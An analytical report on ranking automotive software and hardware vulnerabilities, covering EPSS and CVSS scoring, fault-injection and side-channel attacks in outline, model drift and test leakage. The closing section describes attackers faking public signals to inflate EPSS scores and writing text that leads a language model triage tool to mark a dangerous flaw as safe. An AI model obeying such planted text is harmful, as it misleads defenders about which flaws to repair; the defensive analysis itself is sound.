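Srijita Basu and four colleagues at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology studied 413 automotive vulnerabilities reported from January 2022 to September 2024. Of these, 36.2% were in external applications such as phone apps, websites and cloud services, 23.5% were in chips and embedded software, and 14.8% were in telematics (Öz, 2026, *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected*). About 45% were rated high severity (Nordqvist, 2026, *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services*).

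The researchers compared these figures with a study covering 2010 to 2019 and found that the share of flaws in apps, websites and cloud services had nearly tripled. Part of that increase could have come from a different way of sorting the flaws, so they also applied the earlier study's method to the new records and found that the share still rose.

*Understanding the Changing Landscape of Automotive Software Vulnerabilities* (Basu and Staron, 2025), an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, gives yearly figures. They searched the NVD for automotive terms, removed false matches by hand and assigned each of the remaining 1,663 CVEs to one part of the vehicle or its surroundings. The table shows six of their eight categories for selected years.

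| Where the flaw was | 2018 | 2019 | 2021 | 2023 | January to September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and embedded software | 134 | 334 | 209 | 22 | 1 |
| External applications | 9 | 3 | 41 | 53 | 38 |
| Tools for developing and maintaining vehicles | 10 | 8 | 17 | 41 | 41 |
| Telematics | 11 | 10 | 16 | 22 | 9 |
| ECUs | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 20 |
| Infotainment | 7 | 1 | 5 | 17 | 3 |

Chips and embedded software accounted for 92% of the reported flaws in 2019 and less than 1% in 2024. The change in where people report flaws is real, but it is weak evidence of where the flaws are, and it doesn't show that chips became safe. Basu and Staron attribute the 2019 peak to a large number of reports about Qualcomm chips. Their search also depended on words in the CVE descriptions, so a chip maker's flaws could disappear from the count if it stopped naming its automotive products there.

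The totals also depend on what counts as automotive. For the same 33 months, the yearly figures in the 2025 paper add up to 530 vulnerabilities, compared with 413 in the later study. Mitchell (2026), in *Automotive cyber vulnerabilities more than double in Q2*, reports that PCA Cyber Security, the company that found the PerfektBlue flaws, counted 345 in the second quarter of 2026 alone. Part of that increase may reflect a real rise in vulnerabilities, but the counting methods differ too much to tell how large a part.

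Öz reports that only 17 automotive vulnerabilities from the Gothenburg study period were in KEV, and attackers may have used even those against phones that share the software, not against cars. Most of the 413 vulnerabilities did not appear in any exploitation source the researchers checked. A model trained on those sources can't show whether attackers are ignoring the missing vulnerabilities or exploiting them undetected.

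### Flaws confirmed on real cars

In *Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits*, Wang, Ning and colleagues (2026) avoided some of the problems of public records by testing real vehicles. They held eight competitions in China, each about 15 days long, with 48 vehicles from 19 manufacturers. Contestants received a car and its phone app but no technical documents. They then had to repeat each attack on another car of the same model without any legitimate access to it. The competitions and other reports from researchers produced 649 confirmed vulnerabilities.

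Cloud platforms had 37.8% of the flaws, infotainment systems 32.0% and phone apps about 10%. Together, these three parts, the ones most like ordinary IT, had about 80%. The most common problem was poor access control, including 75 cases of weak passwords. But the contestants had about two weeks per car and may have concentrated on the parts they could test fastest. Wang and colleagues also counted only software flaws, so their results don't cover hardware.

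Not everyone agrees that the main problem has moved outside the car. In *Shifting Gears*, the security company VicOne calls onboard systems the largest and most exposed area. Much of the disagreement may come from how people group the parts. VicOne puts infotainment, driver assistance and ECUs together. When Wang and colleagues use a similar grouping, parts inside the car have 45.8% of the flaws and parts outside have 49.5%.

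### Which parts suit a general model

A carmaker's cloud service runs on the same kinds of servers and databases as an online shop. Basu and Staron found 2 automotive CVEs in 2018 and 40 in 2022 for SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query. Sensors on company networks constantly record attacks of this type, so EPSS has plenty of relevant examples. Its data are less relevant to components more directly involved in driving the vehicle.

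| Part | What it shares with ordinary IT | What a low EPSS score means |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud services and websites | Nearly everything | About as much as for any other server |
| Phone apps | The phone's operating system and common libraries | Something for shared code, little for the carmaker's own |
| Infotainment unit | Android or Linux, a browser, Bluetooth | Something for widely used components |
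| Telematics unit | Some network libraries | Little, because few sensors monitor its connections |
| Brake controller | Hardly anything | Almost nothing |
| Chip hardware | Sometimes the same processor | Almost nothing |

The right-hand column is a judgement based on how the sensors work, since nobody has measured EPSS separately for each part of a vehicle. EPSS suits cloud services best, but the carmaker runs those, not the invented supplier. The supplier can take low scores fairly seriously for its infotainment browser, but it needs other evidence for the brake controller.

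A flaw in a carmaker's own cloud software may never receive a CVE or an EPSS score, even where the technology is ordinary. Wang and colleagues reported the confirmed flaws to the manufacturers and could not publish the details. The infotainment unit can also have flaws that the component list doesn't show. VicOne's *Situational Awareness Report* (2026) describes researchers who took over a European carmaker's infotainment system using administrator credentials built into its software. A scanner that only compares component versions would not find such credentials.

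### Flaws in the hardware

In the surveys, "chips and embedded software" mostly means software that runs on chips, and many of its flaws are ordinary memory errors. A chip maker can usually repair these with an update, though not always quickly. Haraldsson, Staron and colleagues (2025), in *An AUTOSAR-Aligned Architectural Study of Vulnerabilities in Automotive SoC Software*, traced 180 such flaws to 16 root causes and identified modules with long patch delays. Weaknesses in the circuit itself, or in code written permanently into the chip at the factory, are harder to deal with.

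In a fault-injection attack, the attacker disturbs a chip for a tiny fraction of a second, for example by dropping its supply voltage or aiming an electromagnetic pulse at it. The chip may then skip an instruction or read a wrong value. A common target is secure boot, in which each program checks the digital signature of the next before starting it. If the chip skips the instruction that rejects a bad signature, it runs the attacker's program. Most attempts do nothing or crash the chip, so the attacker restarts it automatically and varies the timing, perhaps thousands of times, until an attempt succeeds.

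In a side-channel attack, the attacker measures a chip's power use, electromagnetic emissions or computation time while it works with a secret key. These measurements differ very slightly depending on the key. A single measurement reveals almost nothing, but a statistical analysis of thousands can recover the key without disrupting the chip's normal operation.

A flaw can also be in the boot ROM, the read-only memory that holds the first instructions a chip runs. All later security checks depend on these instructions, and nobody can change them once the chip is made, so an ordinary programming mistake there can last as long as the chip.

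This is why hardware flaws often cannot be patched. The supplier can sometimes make an attack harder with a software update, for instance by repeating an important check after a random delay. It can also replace exposed keys or put a revised chip into new units. Cars already on the road keep the old chip unless a workshop replaces the part.

Many hardware flaws also have no CVE. Some chip makers consider attacks that need physical access out of scope, and test laboratories often find flaws under confidentiality agreements. gHale (2026), in *Cloudy View of Auto's Weak Spot*, reports that the Gothenburg researchers found chip makers vary in how openly they disclose flaws. The CVE system also fits some of these attacks poorly because it records flaws in particular products, while voltage disturbance is a technique that can work on many unprotected chips. Even when a flaw has a CVE, the supplier's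 scanner can't match it unless the component list names the chip and its revision.

Observed exploitation is even rarer. An attacker can buy a second-hand unit and work on it in a private workshop, where no sensor records anything. If the attack yields a genuine key, messages made with it look legitimate, so later attacks may not match any detection signature.

### A documented case: Tesla's infotainment computer

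At the Black Hat security conference in August 2023, researchers from the Technical University of Berlin and independent researcher Oleg Drokin presented a fault-injection attack on Tesla's infotainment computer. The computer's AMD processor contained a small security processor that starts first and checks the software loaded after it. Researchers had already shown the same type of attack on AMD's server chips.

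The team used inexpensive equipment to disturb the supply voltage while the security processor was starting. The attack, which they described as unpatchable, let them run their own software on the infotainment computer and make changes that survived restarts and updates. They could read private data such as the owner's contacts, and potentially unlock features that Tesla sells separately, such as heated rear seats. They could also extract a key that identifies the car to Tesla's internal network.

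The person with the most to gain from this attack might be the car's owner, who has unlimited physical access and a reason to unlock paid features. The need for physical access is therefore less of an obstacle than it sounds to someone who protects servers in a locked room. The damage was limited because each car had its own key, so a key from one car did not let the attacker impersonate the others.

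### A chip attack that scores 6.4

Suppose instead that the invented supplier stored the same secret key in every telematics unit of one model, and that each unit uses it to check commands from the carmaker's server. An attacker buys a unit from a scrapyard, gets past secure boot with a voltage disturbance and copies the key. The attacker can then forge commands that any unit of that model will accept.

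The CVSS 3.1 answers for the chip flaw are AV:P/AC:H/PR:N/UI:N/S:U/C:H/I:H/A:H. They describe a difficult attack that needs physical access but no login and no action by a user, and that causes a complete loss of secrecy, integrity and availability within the flawed component. The base score comes from two sums:

- **Exploitability:** 8.22 × 0.20 (physical access) × 0.44 (difficult attack) × 0.85 (no login) × 0.85 (no user action) = 0.52
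- **Impact:** 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) = 5.87

Together they come to about 6.39, which CVSS rounds up to 6.4, a "medium" score. A team that studies only flaws scoring 7 or more would not look at this one.

CVSS lets an organisation adjust a score to its own environment. If the supplier declares that secrecy, integrity and availability are all especially important in this product, the score stays at 6.4 because the impact is already at the formula's maximum. If the scorer decides that the damage spreads beyond the flawed component, the score becomes 7.1. If the scorer instead rates the later use of the stolen key, which needs only a network, it becomes 8.1. All three scores are defensible, but the first rates the flaw "medium" and the other two rate it "high".

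### The same flaw under ISO/SAE 21434

ISO/SAE 21434 rates attack feasibility as high, medium, low or very low, and an annex gives three example methods for choosing the rating. The simplest is based only on the attacker's access and rates every physical attack "very low". Another uses the exploitability part of CVSS, and a score of 0.52 is also "very low" under that method. A supplier that chooses either method therefore brings the CVSS assumption about physical access into its vehicle risk assessment.

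The remaining method, based on attack potential, adds up points for the effort an attack needs. More points mean a harder attack, which is the reverse of HEAVENS scoring. A total of up to 13 gives high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low and 25 or more very low. The table has separate ratings for extracting the key and for using it after someone has published it.

| Factor | Extracting the key | Using the published key |
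|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a month: 4 | Up to a week: 1 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | Restricted: 3 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited, on the attacker's own unit: 0 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 17 | 9 |
| Feasibility | Medium | High |

The analyst then rates the impact on road users. If forged commands could block emergency calls, a driver might die after a crash, so the analyst could reasonably rate the safety impact as severe. In the annex's example table, severe impact and very low feasibility give a risk value of 2 out of 5. Medium feasibility raises it to 4, and high feasibility to 5. HEAVENS has a different table, so its risk values aren't directly comparable. Before anyone publishes the key, the same flaw can therefore have a risk value of 2 or 4, depending on the method used to rate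 feasibility.

The attack-potential method also has a weakness, because its result depends heavily on the estimated time. If extraction takes up to six months instead of one, the time factor rises from 4 points to 17 and the total to 30, which means very low feasibility. But the attacker needs to do the extraction only once, so an analyst who rates the whole attack by its hardest step would miss how easy it becomes to attack every car after the first.

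The CVSS base score leaves out how many vehicles share a cryptographic key, whether the supplier can replace it remotely, and what a forged command could do to a driver. ISO/SAE 21434 covers harm to the driver, but its standard impact categories don't count vehicles, so one affected car and a million can receive the same rating. *The Threat Landscape of Connected Vehicles* sorted 508 vulnerabilities by those categories, found that 14.6% could disrupt many vehicles or the wider transport network, and calls for changes to the standard to cover such risks. Until the standard changes, a supplier can record the number of vehicles that share a key or chip as a separate factor.

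That number can also go into the expected-harm ranking. Suppose the flaw has a CVE with an EPSS probability of 0.05%, and the supplier rates the harm from a fleet-wide attack at 10,000 points. The expected harm is 5, just below the message library's 6. If the supplier's hardware engineers put the chance that someone extracts and uses the key within 30 days at 0.5%, the expected harm rises to 50 and the flaw ranks first. The engineers' figure is an estimate, but it is specific to this chip and key.

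### Language models on private code

Language models can have a similar problem, because they learn from public code and suppliers' code is mostly private. *Should We Evaluate LLM Based Security Analysis Approaches on Open Source Systems?* (Dozono, Engesser and colleagues, 2025) compared five models on 100 known vulnerabilities from open-source Java projects and 35 from Teamscale, a commercial program with more than 1.7 million lines of code. Teamscale's code and vulnerability reports were not public, so the models were unlikely to have seen either in training.

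The task was to detect vulnerabilities, not rank them. For each vulnerability, the researchers gave a model the files that developers later changed to fix it and asked which methods, or blocks of code, were vulnerable. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one method that the developers had changed. This is easier than searching a whole program because the models started with the right files.

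| Average of five models | Open-source projects | Teamscale |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 56% | 34% |
| Recall | 67% | 45% |

The fall in precision was statistically significant for four of the five models. Recall fell too, so the models also missed more.

Dozono and colleagues attribute the gap to contamination, meaning that the models had probably seen the open-source flaws, their fixes or articles about them in training. They tested this by splitting the open-source cases at 2023, close to when most of the models' training data ended. Results were generally worse on the newer cases, but only two of the five models showed a statistically significant drop on any measure, so contamination is a plausible but unproven explanation.

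Teamscale's flaws may simply be harder than the open-source ones. They come from a single product, and 25 of the 35 concerned access control, compared with 46 of the 100 open-source flaws. GPT-4o did much worse on Teamscale's access-control flaws than on the open-source ones, but slightly better on its injection flaws. General contamination alone doesn't explain this pattern well. The models, which also included Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o3-mini, are now old, and none of the code came from a vehicle. The researchers say the results don't generalise to all private software.

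The test is still a reason to be careful with results such as those from VEX-Bench, which used only open-source projects. If GPT-5.5's recall fell by the same proportion on the supplier's code, it would find about 49 of the 100 affected matches instead of 73. The real drop could be smaller, because a model checking a known CVE can still read the public description and fix, so only the supplier's own code is new to it. The drop could also be larger, because neither this test nor VEX-Bench included C or C++.

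## How rankings lose accuracy as attacks and models change

A model that suits a product today can become less accurate on it later because the mix of reported vulnerabilities changes, attackers change their methods, and vendors replace their models. Almost all measurements of these effects come from general IT. The evidence from vehicles mostly covers how many flaws researchers find, not how attackers use them.

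### Three kinds of change

Let x stand for everything the tool knows about a vulnerability, such as its description, its severity score and whether anyone has published attack code. Let y be 1 if the vulnerability turns out to be dangerous and 0 if it doesn't. For EPSS, "dangerous" means that someone tries to exploit it within 30 days. The probability of meeting a particular combination of x and y is

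P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y|x)

P(x) is how often each kind of vulnerability appears. P(y|x), "the probability of y given x", is how likely a vulnerability is to be dangerous given the inputs, and this is what a model learns to estimate. P(y) is the overall share of dangerous cases.

**A change in P(x).** APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reports that the number of CVEs in early 2026 was more than 46% above the forecast by FIRST, the association that publishes EPSS. The increase was uneven. SecurityBrief US reports that first-quarter disclosures from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, rose by 164%, and that FIRST attributed the rise to AI tools used on Firefox's engine. If the invented supplier's infotainment unit contained that engine, browser flaws would make up more of its 2,000 matches. Even if the model were as accurate as before on each match, other flaws would face more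 competition for the 100 places.

**A change in P(y).** In Martinuz and Ceravolo's test data for CVSS and EPSS, 0.10% of the eligible 2025 CVEs entered KEV during the 180-day test window, compared with 0.07% of those from early 2026. At the 2025 rate, about 16 of the early 2026 CVEs would have entered KEV instead of 11, so the difference could easily be chance.

A real change of this kind makes the probabilities wrong but can leave the order intact. Suppose the share of dangerous cases halves from 2.5% to 1.25%, because AI finds twice as many flaws and attackers use no more of them than before. If dangerous and harmless flaws each look the same as they used to, the odds for every flaw shrink by the same factor:

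(0.0125 / 0.9875) ÷ (0.025 / 0.975) ≈ 0.49

A flaw that the model rates at 10% has odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. The corrected odds are 0.055, a probability of 5.2%. The supplier's top 100 would be the same, but a team that fixes everything the model rates above 10% would be working on many flaws whose corrected probability is below 10%.

**A change in P(y|x)** is the kind that can put flaws in the wrong order. The flaw in the invented message library has a public repair but no public attack code. Suppose attackers used to exploit 20 of every 1,000 such flaws within 30 days, because an expert needed weeks to work back from a repair to an attack. If AI cuts that to a day, they might exploit 60. The model's inputs are the same, so it keeps estimating 2% instead of 6% until its developers retrain it on newer attacks. Flaws with public attack code were already easy to exploit, so their risk hardly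 changes, and the message library's flaw should now rank closer to them than it does.

The danger from a flaw can also fall. Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used Java logging library that became public in 2021, still has a CVSS score of 10. CrowdSec's *How to Prioritise CVEs by Real Exploitation, Beyond CVSS* (2026) gives it a 3 on the company's own scale of current attacks, on which a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-support software gets a 9. CrowdSec, which sells this kind of data, thinks that most of those still scanning for Log4Shell are latecomers, response teams and security testers. The kind of change a supplier faces depends on its tool's inputs. For a tool that uses only the CVSS answers, the decline is a change in P(y|x). EPSS also uses a CVE's age and can learn that attacks on older flaws tend to drop off, so for EPSS part of the decline is a change in x.

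### How AI is changing exploitation

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported that attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September (CyberScoop, November 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). The attackers had paired automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The centre found these attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and it thought good security practice would prevent nearly all of them. This sounds more like a rise in P(y), the overall rate of exploitation, than a change in how the inputs relate to exploitation. If so, EPSS probabilities would be too low for office networks, but the ranking would still be roughly right.

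Speed appears to be a more practical problem. Google's researchers found that attackers are getting better at using AI to turn patches into attacks. According to CrowdSec, exploitation is most dangerous in the first hours and days after release. CrowdSec also notes that a CISA directive now gives US federal agencies 72 hours to fix the highest-risk exploited flaws on publicly exposed systems. Martinuz and Ceravolo's data show roughly how many flaws such a deadline would cover.

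| CVEs in KEV | Published 17 March to 31 December 2025 | Published January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| By day 7 after publication | 70 | 27 |
| Added from day 8 to day 30 | 22 | 6 |
| Added in the next 180 days | 40 | 11 |
| Share of these listed by day 7 | 53% | 61% |

More than half of the listings happened within a week. A supplier that ranks its matches once a quarter would often reach these flaws after CISA had listed them. Ranking them sooner would help with some, but not with those that attackers were using before anyone published a CVE. With only 44 listings in the second group, the difference between 53% and 61% is too small to show that AI has sped anything up.

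Old flaws matter too, especially in cars. The median time from publication to listing was 639 days across all the KEV entries that Motamedi Sedeh and colleagues studied. A library that the supplier chose in 2022 can therefore become a target long after its flaws were published.

A ranking can underrate attacks that combine several minor flaws because it scores each CVE separately. Suppose the infotainment unit has three flaws. One reveals a memory address, another lets a paired phone write outside a buffer, and the third lets an ordinary program gain administrator rights. Each flaw would cause 10 points of harm if exploited alone and has a 1% chance of exploitation, so its expected harm is 0.1. Together, the flaws let a phone take over the unit and attack the gateway to the rest of the car, an outcome the supplier rates at 1,000 points of harm. If there is a 0.5% chance that someone builds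 and uses this combination within 30 days, its expected harm is 5, which is 50 times that of any single flaw. Multiplying the three flaws' probabilities would give one in a million, which is far too low because the same attacker would deliberately use all three.

AI could make such combinations more common, since trying them out is tedious work that is easy to automate. PerfektBlue is evidence that a combination of flaws can work against a vehicle, but not that AI has made this easier. The British finding that the autumn's attacks were not novel is also a reason to doubt that new combinations caused most of the rise.

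For vehicles, the evidence of change is mainly about the discovery of new flaws. IT Brief UK reports that the latest Pwn2Own Automotive hacking contest drew a record 73 entries, and that contestants found previously unknown flaws in Tesla's infotainment system, mainstream infotainment units and common chargers. VicOne's *28 Zero-Day Findings in Less Than Two Days*, which is about robots, links to the company's argument that AI analysis of compiled programs is forcing carmakers to rethink how they protect firmware. This is plausible, and it would mean that suppliers get less protection from keeping their source code private, but VicOne sells vehicle security and so has a commercial interest in the claim.

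VicOne found that automotive incidents in the second quarter of 2026 were still concentrated in enterprise IT. One of its in-vehicle examples, which researchers demonstrated in June, was an infotainment system that accepted software updates signed with publicly available test keys. An attacker needed a USB port and a known key, not an AI-written exploit. The supplier has good reason to expect faster attacks on the ordinary software in its infotainment unit, but a higher estimate for the brake controller would rest on engineering judgement.

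### Why past tests flatter a model

A vulnerability's record grows after attackers start exploiting it. Someone publishes attack code, security companies write advisories, and the CVE gains references. For example, attackers might begin exploiting the message library in March. If a researcher downloads its record in June to test whether a model could have predicted this in January, the model will do very well because the June record contains the consequences of the attack. This is called leakage, which means that information from after the decision gets into the inputs. It's a particular risk for exploit prediction, since Jacobs and colleagues found that the number of references was the most influential single input in EPSS version 3.

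Splitting the data at random can also make a model look more accurate than it will be in real use. If a developer shuffles several years of CVEs and holds some back for testing, the model trains on flaws from December and is then tested on flaws from the previous June, but in real use it has no data from after the date of its prediction.

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Compute-Budgeted Exploitability Evidence Graphs for Prospective Vulnerability Triage*, tried to measure the combined effect. They gave each CVE a decision date, a fixed time after publication, and ranked CVEs with a statistical model that used severity, weakness type and public documents. In the strict test, they trained the model on earlier years, tested it on later ones and removed every document dated after the CVE's decision date. In the loose test, they split the CVEs at random and allowed documents of any date. The strict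 test set had 12,012 CVEs, 457 of them in KEV.

| Share found in the top 50 | Loose test | Strict test | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVEs exploited after the decision date | 4.4% | 0.5% | 8.5 times |
| CVEs with high EPSS scores | 3.0% | 0.6% | 5.0 times |

This result is convincing about the direction of the effect but not its size. With no more than 457 exploited CVEs to find, a share of 0.5% is one or two CVEs, so a single extra hit would have changed the ratio a lot. The paper's main results also give 2.6% for a strict test, without explaining the difference, and against that figure the inflation would be about 1.7 times. Because the loose test changed both the split and the documents, nobody can tell which change inflated the score more.

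When Alpay and Alpay added EPSS scores to the inputs, the share found rose from 2.6% to 6.8%. They had left EPSS out of the standard model because it comes close to revealing the answer. Whether leaving it out is fair depends on the score's date, because a supplier can legitimately use the score available when it ranks a vulnerability, but not a later one. Nucleus' *EPSS Score Is Predictive, but Late* followed 22 of the 122 CVEs that entered KEV between October 2025 and March 2026 and found that their EPSS scores moved 121 times more after the listing than before it. The sample is small and comes from a company that sells vulnerability management, but it shows why testing a model with today's EPSS scores on last year's attacks is nearly worthless.

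Motamedi Sedeh and colleagues took more care to prevent leakage between training and test data when they built ThreatLens. They recorded CVEs as they stood at 233 weekly dates, and 45.7% of the CVEs appeared on more than one date, so a random split could easily have put the same flaw in both training and testing. They trained on earlier weeks, tested on later ones, and removed from the later sets any CVE already used in training. They also removed CVE numbers, exact dates and references from the inputs. A CVE's EPSS score changed between one record and the next in 60.9% of cases, so a record can soon be out of date for someone deciding what to fix. Some leakage may remain, because they could not restore every NVD field to its earlier state.

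In *Enhancing Continual Learning for Software Vulnerability Prediction*, Dou, Bahsi and Guerra-Manzanares (2026) tested a small language model that finds flaws in code rather than ranking CVEs. They divided vulnerable and repaired functions, mostly in C and C++, into 42 two-month periods from 2018 to 2024, then trained the model on each period and tested it on the next. Its average F1 score was 0.651, compared with 0.50 to 0.55 typically for the same model without this training. Training on all earlier periods raised the score only to 0.661 and took almost 16 times as long. Training with a selection of difficult older examples raised it slightly more, to 0.667.

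Old examples add little when the aim is to recognise next month's flaws, but they are still useful to a vehicle supplier because cars contain plenty of older code. Dou and colleagues describe how a model trained only on the latest period gets worse at recognising earlier flaws.

Leakage can affect a supplier's tests even if the supplier trains no model. To test a tool on last year's matches, the supplier has to give the tool last year's CVE records, EPSS scores and component lists. A language model's training data may also include accounts of the attacks, and changing the prompt cannot undo that.

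### When a correct warning looks like a false alarm

Developers retrain models on recent outcomes to keep up with attackers, but the model's own advice affects those outcomes. Suppose 100 flaws share a pattern, and attackers would exploit 30 of them if nobody acted. The tool ranks all 100 high, and engineers repair 80% of them in time. The recorded number of exploited flaws is then

100 × 0.30 × (1 − 0.80) = 6

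A model retrained on this record learns that the pattern carries a risk of 6% instead of 30%. The flaws then rank lower, and the next year engineers repair only 20% of them in time. As a result, attackers exploit 24 of 100. The original warnings were correct, but most of them appear in the record as false alarms because the repairs worked.

This feedback is probably weaker for EPSS than for a private model trained on successful attacks against a single supplier's products. EPSS counts failed attempts too, so its sensors still record an attacker who tries a flaw on a repaired server. One company's repairs barely affect the data, though attackers may lose interest in a flaw once most of the world has patched it.

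The supplier's own analysts create another form of the problem. They fully study 100 of the 2,000 matches and learn nothing certain about the other 1,900. If the supplier records those 1,900 as harmless and trains the next model on them, that model learns to repeat the previous model's choices. For example, if the tool ranked a dangerous flaw 1,500th, the next model would learn to rank similar flaws low.

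Part of the remedy is to record outcomes separately: exploited, repaired before any known attack, studied and found harmless, and never studied. Only the last gives no information about the danger, and a vulnerability that was repaired was not necessarily harmless. Testing directly whether a vulnerability can be exploited is better still. *FORGE* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that attempts real exploitation and records how far it gets. It notes that EPSS takes the existence of attack code as an input without checking that the code works, beyond what its data partners report, and that no automated system feeds exploitation results back into such models at scale. If the supplier's engineers show on a test bench that they can take over the telematics unit, that result stays true of the old software even if every car is repaired before it is attacked.

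### When the model changes but the world does not

FIRST began publishing EPSS version 5 on 15 June 2026, according to Martinuz and Ceravolo, who cite FIRST's archive. The new version scores more than 318,000 CVEs, according to Empirical Security, so the change affected every product's ranking at once.

The independent tracker cvelogic keeps a history of each score. These ten CVEs show what the change could do.

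| CVE | Last score before the change | Score on 15 June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-5366 | 13.40% | 1.10% | Fell to a twelfth |
| CVE-2024-34026 | 8.70% | 2.41% | Fell to less than a third |
| CVE-2026-9513 | 4.84% | 1.06% | Fell to less than a quarter |
| CVE-2024-5613 | 1.68% | 0.39% | Fell to less than a quarter |
| CVE-2025-15607 | 0.31% | 1.95% | Rose 6 times |
| CVE-2026-5613 | 0.09% | 0.69% | Rose 8 times |
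| CVE-2026-5849 | 0.08% | 0.63% | Rose 8 times |
| CVE-2026-3613 | 0.07% | 0.71% | Rose 10 times |
| CVE-2026-5213 | 0.04% | 0.71% | Rose 18 times |
| CVE-2024-46413 | 0.02% | 0.25% | Rose 12 times |

It's very unlikely that attackers' interest in all ten CVEs changed on the same Monday. The last CVE in the table had kept the same score for almost ten months. In this group the higher scores fell and the lowest rose, but ten CVEs are too few to show how common either change was.

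A team with a fixed threshold would have seen its work change overnight. At a threshold of 10%, CVE-2025-5366 drops off the list, and it also falls below the 8.8% threshold that Shimizu and Hashimoto used. At 1%, the number that qualify stays at four of the ten, but CVE-2025-15607 replaces CVE-2024-5613. At 0.5%, the number that qualify rises from four to eight.

The effect on expected harm can be larger. Suppose the change had cut the message library's probability from 2% to 0.5% and raised the brake controller's from 0.1% to 0.7%. The library's expected harm would fall from 6 to 1.5, and the brake controller's would rise from 10 to 70. The brake flaw was slightly ahead before, and its expected harm would now be almost fifty times the library's, although nothing had happened to either product.

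The meaning of a threshold also changed in the previous update, from version 3 to version 4. Empirical Security's *EPSS* shows that the same threshold produced different amounts of work in the two versions, with the workload curves crossing at about 2.5%. The company thinks the cause was probably new training data, especially on malware. The score is a probability of recorded exploitation, so the wider definition of exploitation changed what the score estimates (y in the notation above).

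Scores can also jump within a version. CVE-2024-34026 fell from 11.94% to 1.82% on 18 November 2025 and returned to exactly 11.94% on 21 November. CVE-2024-5613 rose on the first date and returned to its old value on the second. A temporary fault in the input data seems a better explanation than a three-day pause in attacks. Such jumps complicate the advice in runZero's *Not just the score* to treat a sudden rise as an early sign of trouble. The advice is ordinarily reasonable, but following it on 15 June would have raised alarms for six of the ten CVEs in the table.

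Sometimes nobody can tell afterwards how much each cause contributed to a change in score. For CVE-2024-45434, one of the PerfektBlue flaws, cvelogic's *CVE 2024 45434* lists a score of 2.49% on 29 May 2026. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, lists 7.46% on 14 November. The threefold rise could come from the new version, growing interest in the flaw, or both. A supplier that had saved the scores from 14 and 15 June could tell how much of the rise came from the new version.

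Commercial ratings change in the same way. Tenable told customers in *Vulnerability Priority Rating* that a new model would replace the old one on 1 July 2026, that scores might change, and that most programs using the rating would need no alteration. A supplier's program could therefore keep reading the same field but receive scores from a different model. If the supplier saves the model version and date with each score, as *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* (2026) recommends, it can at least recognise a version change and choose its threshold again. Taking the 100 highest-ranked vulnerabilities instead of all those above a threshold keeps the workload steady, although a new version may still change which vulnerabilities are in the top 100.

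### A weakness with no precedent

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public and say the weaknesses do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers.

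A ranking tool cannot use this announcement, because it gives no affected component or version for the scanner to match. Even if someone names an algorithm later, a component list normally shows which cryptographic library a product contains, not which algorithms the product uses. EPSS would have few similar cases to learn from, because most past flaws in cryptographic software were coding mistakes, not mathematical ones. If the weakness did get a CVE, EPSS would still produce a probability that looked as precise as any other.

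The supplier's exposure could also be much wider than a single match suggests. The same algorithm might protect the telematics unit's connection to the carmaker's server, the signatures on updates and the check that runs when the brake controller starts. A repair that relies on the weakened signature would be suspect, and the supplier can't replace an algorithm fixed in a chip's boot ROM. The supplier can, however, list now where each product uses each algorithm and whether an update could replace it. Engineers could then start work the day an algorithm is reported as weak, without waiting for a score.

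## How an attacker could mislead or exploit the ranking tool

An attacker can deliberately cause some of the errors described so far, by faking the signals behind a score or by writing text that leads a language model to mark a dangerous flaw as safe. The tool's records are also worth stealing. The evidence comes from general IT, although one test used code in C and C++, the languages of most ECU software.

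### What there is to attack

The invented supplier needs to protect its ranking, its list of unfixed flaws, and its source code and component lists. The ranking decides which 100 matches analysts study, so anyone who alters it can change which flaws get repaired. The list of unfixed flaws shows which products are open to attack and, where an analyst has finished a study, how to attack them. A thief could use that list for months, because an update takes that long. Source code and component lists help an outsider find flaws that the supplier doesn't know about.

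Attackers may target the tool for different reasons. A criminal group that plans to use the message-library flaw wants it to stay low in the ranking until the group attacks. A company that sells the supplier a part might hide a flaw in it to avoid paying for the repair. A competitor or an intelligence service would probably rather read the records than alter them.

Attackers also differ in what they can reach. Anyone can post on GitHub or social media, and almost anyone can request a CVE. Fewer people can change an open-source library. To falsify a modem maker's component list, an attacker has to work there or break in.

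### False public signals

EPSS uses public activity, such as published attack code and social media posts, as evidence that attackers are interested in a flaw. In December 2024, Ikar, a data scientist at the security company Morphisec, tried to fake that activity for CVE-2017-1235, an old flaw with few mentions on Twitter and no attack code on GitHub (Ikar, 2024, *Exploiting Trusted Systems*). Ikar posted ChatGPT-written tweets about the flaw and created a GitHub repository named as if it contained an exploit, though it held only an empty file.

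The flaw's score rose from 0.1 to 0.14, moving it from the 41st to the 51st percentile. Ikar gives no unit, but the scores must be percentages, since the vast majority of CVEs score below 1%, according to the US health agency CMS. If scores among the supplier's 2,000 matches were distributed as they are among all CVEs, the flaw would have climbed from about 1,180th place to 980th, still far from the top 100.

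This was one test on one CVE, with no comparison group. Ikar acknowledges that something else could have changed the score, but thinks this unlikely because the score had changed only once before, more than a year earlier. Ikar's employer also sells a competing way to prioritize vulnerabilities. Still, the result is plausible, because version 3 of EPSS recorded only whether attack code existed, not whether it worked.

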